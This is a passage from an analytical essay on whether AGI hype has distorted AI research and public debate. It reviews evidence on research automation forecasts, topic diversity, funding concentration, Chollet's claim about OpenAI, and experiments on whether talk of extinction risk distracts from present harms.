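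Part of their evidence is what has already happened at Anthropic, which reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The rest of their evidence is a model of what would follow full automation. OpenAI can generate around 10¹³ tokens a day, and an AI system needs roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. That would be enough for 20 million artificial researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower.

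Whether so many researchers would speed up progress depends on how fast good ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort. Each improvement in AI adds enough research capacity to bring the next one sooner if *r* is above 1, but progress slows if it is below 1. Estimates from three fields of AI research average about 1.4. At that value, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

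The calculation is clear, but its inputs are weak. For two of the three fields, the 90 per cent intervals for *r* extend below 1. The historical data come from years when computing power was also growing rapidly, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from hardware. The timing is also hard to achieve, because the ninth doubling would have to take about two weeks, while a large training run can now take three months or more. Chan and colleagues list such delays among the obstacles and suggest ways around them, but admit they have no direct evidence of how much the delays would matter.

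In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless". They describe Chan and colleagues as predicting that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. But Chan and colleagues offer a tentative extrapolation in which AI can complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They give no date for full automation, and say only that the possibility of it over the next few years "should be taken seriously".

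If a 27-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 1,100 hours by mid-2028, or more than six months of full-time work. If the horizon instead starts at the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies for OpenAI's own work, the same growth rate brings it to between one and two working days. The two starting figures use different success rates, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of measure clearly affects the result more than any plausible error in the doubling time.

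Hattiangadi and colleagues rightly point out that progress in AI depends on many things, including hardware, data and perhaps discoveries about the mind that nobody has made yet, and that any of them could hold up the rest. Chan and colleagues would mostly agree, since they discuss computing power, data and hard-to-automate tasks at length. The two groups disagree about what to conclude. Hattiangadi and colleagues move from "highly uncertain" to the view that AGI soon is pure speculation and that any rational estimate of the resulting danger must be tiny. But uncertainty about whether bottlenecks will hold up AGI doesn't justify being nearly sure that they will.

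Their other arguments are weaker. If anyone knew how to achieve AGI, they write, "they would have done so already", but people often know how to build something before they have the money, the machines or the time. They also ask why machines should be able to build something more intelligent than people if people can't do it themselves. Chess programs have long beaten the people who wrote them, and the proofs of 2026 solved problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve. Both examples show that a machine can surpass its makers, though not that AI will find a way to AGI. They claim there is "no evidence" for self-improvement, but AI already does part of the research at the companies that build it.

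It is fairer to criticize the quality of that evidence, much of which comes from companies that benefit from the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempted an outside check, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Largely because of this estimate, whose underlying evidence outsiders can't examine, all of them now expect an AI researcher better than any human team to arrive in 2027.

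Some forecasters take AGI seriously but are less sure that it is close. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, could grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, but allows that human-level AGI may take more than a few years.

The main question is whether skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to choosing which problems are worth working on. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes METR's November tests, which included some of this harder work. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They were also asked to design new evaluations of AI systems, a routine part of AI research, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. If that weakness persists, AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code, but people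 would still have to decide what the laboratory should try next.

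## Effects on research topics, money and computing power

Premise 4 of the distortion argument is that claims about AGI and language models changed what AI researchers chose to work on. Critics who make this point often treat three claims as one: that the range of research topics narrowed, that money, people and computing power became concentrated in a few companies, and that hype caused these changes. A field can narrow without any hype, for example because one method works much better than the rest, so evidence for the first two claims doesn't show that hype was the cause.

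### How varied AI research was when GPT-3 arrived

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) gives the most detailed measurement of research topics. Its results, first circulated in 2020, draw on 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a free online archive. GPT-3 had been released only three months earlier, so the study describes the field as it was when GPT-3 appeared and can't show how GPT-3 changed it.

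Klinger and colleagues began with about 89,000 papers that researchers had filed under AI or machine learning. They used software to pick out terms that were unusually common in those papers and to add papers from other categories that used the same terms heavily. A topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same abstracts, sorted the vocabulary into 750 topics. One topic contained "ads", "click" and "revenue", and another "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare". Klinger and colleagues threw out 193 topics, most of them stock academic phrases, and calculated the share of each year's research that dealt with each remaining topic.

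A field is diverse if it has many topics that differ a lot from one another and spreads its effort evenly over them. No single number captures all of this, so the study used three measures, each in several variants. Here *p*ᵢ is the share of topic *i*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between topics *i* and *j*, which is large when the two rarely occur in the same paper.

- Balance depends only on the shares. One version is the concentration index Σ *p*ᵢ², which economists also use to detect monopolies. A lower value means more diversity.
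- Rao–Stirling diversity, Σ *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ, is the average distance between two topics drawn at random according to their shares.
- Weitzman diversity adds up the distances in a family tree of all the topics and ignores how common each one is.

Suppose a field has four topics, each at distance 1 from the others, and one of them grows from a quarter of the work to 70 per cent.

| Measure | Four equal topics | One topic at 70%, three at 10% |
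|---|---|---|
| Concentration index | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Rao–Stirling diversity | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Weitzman diversity | No topic has disappeared | Same value as before |

In the real data, balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning took off, and stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman diversity mostly levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different way of finding AI papers, with a different topic model, and with a sample of 1,000 papers from each year. The results again mostly showed a rise followed by a plateau, and in some cases a decline.

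The variety of AI research levelled off rather than shrank, so the question mark in the paper's title is justified. But the field was growing extremely fast at the time, and the extra work added little variety. About 60 per cent of the AI papers in the collection appeared after 2018, and AI accounted for a fifth of everything posted on the archive in the first half of 2020.

The changes in topics' shares of the total only partly fit the critics' account. Computer vision and language gained share, while symbolic methods and statistical techniques outside deep learning lost it. But the category "Computers and Society" also gained, and it includes AI for health and education and research on ethics, which critics usually list among the subjects that hype has displaced.

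### What companies worked on

Companies accounted for about 10 per cent of the institutional contributions to AI papers, ten times their share in the rest of the archive. Klinger and colleagues found that research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure. They compared repeated random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, so that the larger group would not seem more diverse simply because of its size.

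They also checked whether this held for individual organisations, using 188 that had published at least 75 AI papers. The model was a simple regression:

diversity = α + β₁ (company or not) + β₂ log(number of papers) + β₃ (year) + error

A negative β₁ means that companies research a narrower range of topics than other organisations that publish equally often. It was negative in all twelve estimates based on balance or Rao–Stirling diversity, but only three were more than two standard errors from zero. Some Weitzman estimates were positive and others negative. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, though with wide margins of error. Narrowness may have as much to do with being at the centre of the field as with making a profit.

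Companies and universities differed more clearly in subject matter. Companies specialised in recommendation systems, advertising, reinforcement learning and getting more out of graphics processors. Universities did relatively more on medical scans, patient care, epidemics and the legal and ethical side of AI. Klinger and colleagues found that research involving companies had more influence than academic research. If that influence pulls the rest of the field towards companies' interests, the subjects universities favour are likely to suffer.

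None of this depended on talk of AGI. A company that sells advertising would study clicks whether or not anyone promised general intelligence.

### What changed afterwards

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) cover the years that Klinger and colleagues could not. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, they analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five fields. For each year, they took pairs of papers from the same field and calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between them, which measures how much their relative word frequencies differ. It runs from 0 when the frequencies are identical to 1 when the papers have no words in common. They repeated the calculation using only scientific terms.

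The average distance fell at an almost constant rate in computer science, as the field gathered around deep learning and later generative AI, but hardly changed in physics and mathematics. The fall was well under way before GPT-3 and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. If excitement over GPT-3 and ChatGPT had narrowed the field, the fall should have sped up.

Part of the fall may come from standard wording and headings rather than from changes in topics. Papers in the health and life sciences also seemed to become more alike, especially after 2022, but Bekkerman and colleagues found that much of the similarity came from standard statements on licensing and contributors' roles. Removing 105 such phrases nearly eliminated the trend. They made no such correction for computer science, where the share of papers that follow a standard order of seven sections rose from 1 to 19 per cent over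 the decade. Shared headings probably can't explain the whole decline, since the most common technical terms were also converging.

Klinger and colleagues found that diversity in AI research rose until 2017, while Bekkerman and colleagues found that diversity across all of computer science declined from 2015. Both findings can be true. If AI takes up a growing part of computer science, two papers picked at random from the whole field are more likely to both be about AI, so computer science becomes more uniform even if AI research doesn't.

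Word counts also don't show changes in method, which many researchers felt strongly. A team that translates medical records, for example, can keep its topic but replace all its methods with a language model. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in language technology for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. The interviewees recognised much of the rush to large models from earlier cycles in their field, but saw no precedent for some changes in how the field used benchmarks and shared software. Their accounts suggest that the switch partly followed a familiar pattern, in which many researchers take up a method after it succeeds.

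*Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2024) covers nearly 17,000 papers on language models. Half of the first authors in 2023 had come from other parts of computer science. This is the best sign that research effort shifted, because a researcher who takes up language models usually has less time for other topics. Yet the number of language-model papers filed under "Computers and Society" grew about twentyfold, so some of the newcomers were studying the harms and social effects that critics wanted people to study. Companies' share of the papers fell that year, largely because Google and other big firms published less.

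### The argument of *Stochastic Parrots*

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), written within a year of GPT-3's release, made the classic case that the effort going into ever larger language models was misdirected. It asked whether language models could be too big. Google opposed its publication, and the dispute ended with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the company's work on AI ethics, leaving Google. Klinger and colleagues describe both departures as dismissals, while Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.

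Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that training ever larger models uses a great deal of money and energy, often for small improvements. They cited an estimate that an automated search for a better network design raised the score of an English–German translation system by 0.1 points for about $150,000 in computing. They also argued that the people harmed by the environmental effects often don't benefit from the models. For example, climate change threatens the Maldives, but nobody at the time was building large models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

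"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a huge collection of web text isn't necessarily diverse, because young people and people in rich countries write much more of the web than others do, and automatic filters can remove the language of minorities along with abuse. The collections had also grown too large to document properly. Researchers who train models first and document the data later build up what the paper calls "documentation debt", and may never find out what their models learned from.

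As language models beat one test of language understanding after another, researchers wrote harder tests. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that the models did well on these tests without understanding language. They built on Bender and Koller's argument that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone, and called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together bits of language according to their probabilities. If they are right, researchers who measure progress by such tests can believe they are advancing quickly while getting no closer to their goal.

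All this leads to an opportunity cost. Bender, Gebru and colleagues write that "researchers pour effort away from directions requiring less resources", a line that Klinger and colleagues quote. Bender and Gebru's group wanted researchers to weigh costs and risks before starting a project, choose and document their data carefully, report how much energy they use, and study how models do what they do. They didn't oppose all uses of the technology, and noted for example that better automatic captions would help deaf people.

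The paper's step about progress has held up worst. Systems built on language models now prove long-standing conjectures, so the effort put into them has led to practical progress, whether or not they understand meaning. The points about cost and documentation don't depend on that step and have held up much better. The training runs of 2026 are vastly larger than the ones the paper warned about, and companies disclose less about their data than OpenAI did for GPT-3.

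Showing that large models are expensive and risky, though, doesn't show that effort spent on them was misdirected. That would require evidence that the same researchers would have achieved more elsewhere, and the paper didn't compare what each research direction produces. Some of the work it recommended also needed large models to exist first, since researchers can't study how a capable language model solves a problem until somebody has built one.

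### What AI researchers told the AAAI

Asking researchers may be a better way than counting words to find out whether hype affects their choices. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scholarly societies, surveyed its community for a study by 24 senior researchers and published the results in March 2025 (AAAI (2025), *Future of AI Research*). Of the 475 people who answered, 67 per cent worked mainly at universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America, with a fifth each in Asia and Europe.

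Four of the answers bear directly on the distortion argument.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Current perceptions of AI's abilities match "the reality of AI research and development" | 79% disagreed, including 32% who disagreed strongly |
| "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?" | 74% said that hype drives the directions of research, 12% that theoretical research suffers, 4% that fewer students are interested in academic research |
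| Will "scaling up current AI approaches" yield AGI? | 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely |
| Which should have priority, an acceptable balance of risks and benefits or the direct pursuit of AGI? | 77% chose the balance, 23% AGI |

The first two questions come from the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* (Brooks, 2025). Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, chaired it and warned that the respondents had selected themselves. People chose which subjects to answer questions about, and only 36 per cent, about 171 people, chose this one. Some 127 of them, or 27 per cent of the whole sample, said that hype steers research. People who had no opinion on hype, or didn't think it much of a problem, had less reason to choose the subject.

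The wording was also leading. It asked in what way a mismatch is hindering research, so anyone who thought it wasn't had to object to the question. The answers show signs of this. About 90 per cent picked a way the mismatch did harm, although only 79 per cent had just denied that perception matched reality, so at least a tenth named a harm from a mismatch they hadn't said existed. The first statement is also ambiguous, since a researcher who thought that the public underestimates AI would have disagreed with it too. Brooks read the answers as showing that people's perception was "overblown", which is probably what most respondents meant, but they weren't asked that.

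Even so, the answers of the 127 researchers who say that hype drives their field are some evidence, because these researchers have seen grant applications, hiring and students' choices at first hand. One respondent to the questions on ethics complained, "My students graduate and do exactly the opposite of what the world needs". Of those who answered these questions, 58 per cent were concerned about a lack of resources for research on AI ethics. But a survey can't separate the effects of hype from those of success. A researcher whose colleagues have all switched to language models may blame hype when the colleagues switched because they found that the models worked.

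Brooks also gives an example of hype changing what researchers outside AI study. Social scientists studied what jobs displaced truck drivers could move into because forecasters had predicted self-driving trucks within a few years. The trucks did not arrive on time, so the technology's success can't explain why the research was done. This is the kind of evidence required to support premise 4, though the forecasts were about driving rather than AGI.

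The result on scaling became much better known than the others, and the press made it sound more specific than it was. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported it as a finding about scaling up large language models, but the question covered all current approaches. TechSpot and Live Science also presented the 76 per cent as a share of all 475 respondents, but respondents chose which subjects to answer questions on, so presumably fewer answered this one. In *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, van der Weij drew attention to the preference for balancing risks and benefits, which received much less coverage. This preference suggests that many AI researchers don't share the largest companies' goal of building AGI, although a person could want AGI and still rank safety above it.

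Events since then have made the scaling answer harder to interpret. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, just as companies began using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason before answering. The sceptics were right if "current AI approaches" meant larger versions of GPT-4, because companies had to add a good deal more, but their position looks weaker if the phrase included the new reasoning models, refined versions of which produced the mathematics of 2026. The survey's questions on reasoning give a hint of what respondents had in mind. Of those who answered them, 62 per cent thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons like a person. The models of 2026 do use symbolic tools such as proof checkers, but a language model usually runs them.

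According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, forecasts of when AGI would arrive moved sharply earlier around the turn of 2025 and later again in the second half of that year, and then in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. A single survey from early 2025 therefore reflects opinion at only one point in these shifts.

### Whether OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years

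Chollet's complaint differs from most others because he wants AGI and thinks the hype has delayed it. In June 2024 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had delayed AGI by "quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years", because it had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing and set off a rush in which "LLMs have sucked the oxygen out of the room". He thought language models led away from AGI. He recalled that in 2015 or 2016 perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI, but they made faster progress because they explored more directions.

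GPT-3 was four years old at the time, so even if all progress towards AGI had stopped on the day of its release, the delay so far would have been four years, less than the figures given. The claim makes sense only as a forecast that the field would keep pursuing the wrong approach for years to come, and that forecast can be tested.

Chollet's own puzzles were the first test of his view. On the original set, ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o reached only 5 per cent in 2024, which seemed to support him. Mike Knoop, who launched a prize for the puzzles with Chollet that June, expected them to remain unsolved for years. Six months later, OpenAI, the company Chollet had accused of holding back AGI, reached 87.5 per cent with o3, a language model, when it could use a very large amount of computing power. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3", Chollet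 wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2024).

Language models also solved the harder puzzles. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that the best verified score on the newest games was 0.51 per cent in March 2026 and 7.78 per cent in July. They reached 99 per cent on the public games that summer by giving existing models a better procedure. The model must write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. This is close to the program synthesis that Chollet favours, except that a language model writes the program.

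Chollet could reply that this proves his point. Language models had to acquire new abilities before they could solve his puzzles, and researchers might have found the necessary ideas sooner if fewer of them had been making models bigger. Some delay is possible. Knoop says that in January 2022 he was surprised by what language models could do, when a paper showed that they solve problems better if they first write out the steps. OpenAI's first reasoning model came more than two and a half years later. A field with more varied interests might have gotten there faster, though it might also have lacked the large models that the idea needs to work well. Either way, the possible delay is closer to a couple of years than to ten.

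Klinger and colleagues found that the variety of AI research rose until 2017 and then stalled, which gives some support to his memory of the mid-2010s as a more open-ended time. But more variety doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Whether progress was faster then depends on the measure, and it is faster in 2026 if measured by solved mathematics problems or hours of programming work.

The complaint about secrecy is better supported. On the same podcast, Knoop pointed out that the papers on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini gave no technical detail, although the transformer design behind both models came from open research. Secrecy makes laboratories repeat one another's work and keeps universities from checking it, but it has not stopped ideas from spreading. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining the training, which delayed outsiders by about four months,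 until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that achieved similar results.

The neglected approaches also survived. In December 2026 four teams passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of puzzles, in a contest whose best score the year before had been 24 per cent (Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*). Their programs run offline and are free for anyone to use. The field gained ground through symbolic reasoning and through systems that adapt while they work on a puzzle, which are the kinds of ideas Chollet had hoped prize money would draw people to. The money was small by the industry's standards, so the hype evidently left some room for this work.

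Chollet's claim is still repeated, although the evidence no longer supports it. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated it in October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, a month after OpenAI's Astra had learned most of the newest games in fewer moves than people need.

### Private money and public budgets

The concentration of resources is much less open to doubt. Generative AI companies raised $56 billion in venture capital in 2024, according to Live Science. The US National Science Foundation, which supports basic research in nearly every science at American universities, had a budget of about $9 billion that year and says it spends a little over $700 million a year on AI. Private investors put about six times as much into generative AI as the foundation spent on everything, and about 80 times what it spent on AI. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026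 was more than three times the foundation's annual budget.

These sums aren't strictly comparable. A start-up spends much of its capital on serving customers, sales and marketing, while nearly all of the foundation's money goes to research and teaching. But the most expensive item in frontier research is computing power, and no university could afford the processors that OpenAI used to train Astra. Even testing such a model can strain an academic budget. ARC Prize put the cost of using its newest games to test Astra, in the standard set-up, at $26,000.

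AAAI reported that more and more researchers work for companies because companies have the hardware, and that this raises questions about what universities are for in AI and how they can keep their students and staff. Klinger and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Ahmed and Wahed, which found a "compute divide" with companies and their partners at elite universities on one side and smaller institutions on the other. That divide, too, opened before GPT-3. A few companies control the largest experiments, but they don't write most of the papers. The 15 companies that published most took part in about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019, and in just under a fifth by early 2020, because the rest of the field, working with smaller experiments, increased its output faster.

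Some people in the field think the money is badly spent. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the AAAI panel, called the vast investments in scaling misplaced because no comparable effort went into understanding the systems, TechSpot reported. His criticism is about the balance between scaling and understanding, and it can hold even if language models aren't a dead end. A company that spends billions on training could afford far more research into the resulting models.

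### Where the money would have gone

Private investment can grow enormously without taking anything from neglected work, because venture capitalists invest to make a profit. If language models had never attracted them, most would have looked for other companies with high expected returns, and few would have funded research on screen readers or the ethics of policing software. The $56 billion should therefore not be treated as money that would otherwise have paid for medical AI, assistive technology or university laboratories.

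Other resources are harder to replace. A doctoral student can write only one thesis, and an experienced researcher who joins OpenAI can't also run a university group on medical imaging. Universities and hospitals buy graphics processors in the same market as the largest companies. Public budgets are usually fixed for the year, so funding a language model project often means not funding another project. The case for displacement is strongest for people, processors and public grants, but the figures critics quote most often provide the least evidence of it.

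Part of the private money also reached other fields. Klinger and colleagues found that companies were over-represented in a topic about source code and GitHub, and suggested that companies were more likely to release code that others could build on. The big companies sponsor many of the free software packages that academic researchers use every day. Biologists around the world now use Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Language models help scientists with programming and writing, although Bekkerman and colleagues found that they had changed the larger patterns of science very little by 2025. These benefits don't fully make up for a field's loss of its students.

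### Whether hype was the cause

A field can concentrate on one method even if nobody exaggerates its promise. Klinger and colleagues describe how this happens with many technologies. Once a design takes the lead, people build tools, train specialists and collect data for it, which makes it more attractive, even if a rival might eventually have been better. Luck can decide which design gets the lead. Deep learning, for example, needed graphics processors, which manufacturers had already developed for video games. Each researcher then has good reasons to join the majority, because work on alternatives benefits the whole field, but only the few who do it bear the disadvantages. The petrol engine became dominant in much the same way, and few engineers worked on electric cars for most of the following century.

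This explanation fits the dates. The variety of AI research stopped growing in 2017, computer science was already becoming more uniform in 2015, and Ahmed and Wahed traced the growing weight of large companies back to 2012. Hype about GPT-3 can't have caused any of these trends. It could have strengthened them later, but computer science as a whole didn't become uniform any faster.

Hype more plausibly affected the amount of money and how quickly it came, because investors pay for what they expect a company to become. But if talk of AGI were driving the investment, it should fall when people lose faith in AGI. The second half of 2025 offers a rough test. 80,000 Hours describes a swing in mood against early AGI in those months, yet Nvidia made its $30 billion investment in OpenAI the following February. That deal is weak evidence, because optimism had begun to return by then and Nvidia sells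 chips to OpenAI. Investors may also have cared less about forecasts of AGI than about how many people were already using the products.

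## Effects on public debate and policy

Premise 4 of the distortion argument is about public attention as well as research. Many critics believe that talk of future AGI, hopeful or fearful, leaves less attention for the present harms of deployed AI systems. This view, known as the distraction argument, spread in 2023, when the heads of AI companies warned that their technology might wipe out humanity, and it returned in September 2026, when several of them called for a slower pace.

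### Four premises

Set out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. The public, journalists and lawmakers have limited attention.
2. Talk of AGI takes a large share of the attention they give to AI.
3. Present harms get less attention as a result.
4. Policy on those harms is therefore weaker than it would have been.

Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender argued for focusing on AI's present harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers out of wages. They accused company labs of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Bender also told a House committee that people who mistake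 fluent output for understanding can end up worrying about fantasies instead of real harms.

Talk of AGI doesn't necessarily draw attention away from AI's present harms, even though attention is limited. A senator who spends an hour on AGI might otherwise have spent it on tax policy rather than facial recognition, and one worry about AI can lead people to others. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a late 2023 post on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom worry about extinction, collects nine statements from that year of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The post identifies a proposed mechanism in only one of them, an essay in Noema. The essay argues that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so a whole society's attention can settle on one thing. This makes a trade-off plausible but doesn't indicate how large it is. Agüera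 y Arcas, one of the essay's four writers, declared three months later that AGI had already arrived, so a person can believe in AGI and still think that talk of extinction is a distraction.

### The pause letter and the reply

The dispute became public with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated eight days after GPT-4's release. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, among other works, as evidence that AI posed profound risks.

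Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote that paper, objected to the letter at the end of March. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". In AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Sarah Myers West said that a focus on hypothetical, long-term risks distracts from the regulation needed now.

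DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* also addresses responsibility for the harms, which its summary traces to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". If the danger is a mind that escapes control, the company that built it can look like one more potential victim. Responsibility is clearer with a biased hiring program, because somebody chose to sell it and somebody chose to use it.

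The letter's signatories did address present harms, however. They asked about propaganda and lost jobs before asking about nonhuman minds, and they called for independent audits, new regulators and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Most of these measures would also have served the critics' purposes. Readers may still have come away thinking mainly about runaway machines, which is what the critics meant by "overshadowed", but confirming this would require evidence about readers.

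On 30 May, Altman, Hassabis, Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement, quoted by Goudarzi (2023), that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and named no present harm. *Nature* responded with an editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, which called fearmongering about existential risks unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks". Others, including Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, rejected the choice between present harms and uncertain future ones. She cited a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study that wanted urgent attention to both, as reported in VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

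### What headlines about extinction do to readers

Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) of the University of Zurich tested the distraction argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses beforehand so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

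Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing style consistent across groups, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

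The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read about existential risk, compared with the control group. "Not significant" means that, after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, chance could easily explain the change.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
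| AI's ability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more inclined to think AI capable of present harms. Only the fall of 0.42 points in May supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold after the correction. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The two estimates average to a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so the headlines may have had a small effect of this kind but probably not a large one.

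In the June experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two kinds as about equally serious if they happened. This is odd because existential harms include the end of humanity, and it suggests the impact question was a poor measure of how bad people thought each outcome would be.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments don't support so strong a conclusion, because participants read five headlines and then answered questions, which is very different from months of news coverage. The distraction argument also depends on scarcity, which a rating scale leaves out because a participant can give every harm a ten. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement,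 saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Talk of extinction may also hold the public's attention less than critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to interest people in AI policy, write that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement. They report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

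### Newsrooms and legislatures

Newspapers have limited space and legislative committees have limited time for hearings, so editors could drop stories about biased software and lawmakers could turn to other issues even if voters still cared about it. Surveys of individuals would not detect this shift. In Free Press's *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, campaigners including Gebru complained that technology executives and their publicity departments had long defined how the media covered the risks of technology. The Zurich experiments can neither support nor refute this complaint because it concerns newsrooms.

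The obvious way to test whether present harms received less attention after the spring of 2023 would be to count news stories and laws on each kind of risk, year by year. *Attention on existential risk from AI* offers a rough version for 2023. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on liability for content, privacy technology, workers' rights, disclosure of AI-made content, electoral interference, deepfakes, and transparency, all of which deal mainly with present harms. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini, a leading critic of biased facial recognition, called it "quite comprehensive". But bills are easy to introduce, so counting them shows what politicians wanted to be seen working on more than what they achieved.

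The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. This division of labour is reasonable as long as those governments do deal with them.

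Funding for work on AI's present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League a grant worth about $114,000 a year in 2021 and one worth about $443,000 a year in August 2023. The foundation's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work.

The post also used Google search data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other subjects, including critics of the industry, their organisations and particular harms. Only four effects were distinguishable from zero. Interest in Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League rose with interest in existential risk, while interest in copyright and "AI ethics" fell. The model assumes that no outside factor influenced both kinds of interest, which the post acknowledges is unrealistic.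 Several critics, including Bender and Signal president Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster during the wave of warnings. The pause letter also gave reporters a reason to quote its critics.

The author is not neutral, having worked in AI governance and being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to those who worry about present harms. Nearly all the comparisons are also with the period before the warnings, when there was less interest in AI overall. If coverage of AI tripled while the share that dealt with present harms fell by half, those harms would still get 50% more coverage than before. The 2023 figures are therefore good evidence against an outright decline in attention to present harms, but they don't rule out a decline in its share of the total.

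### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

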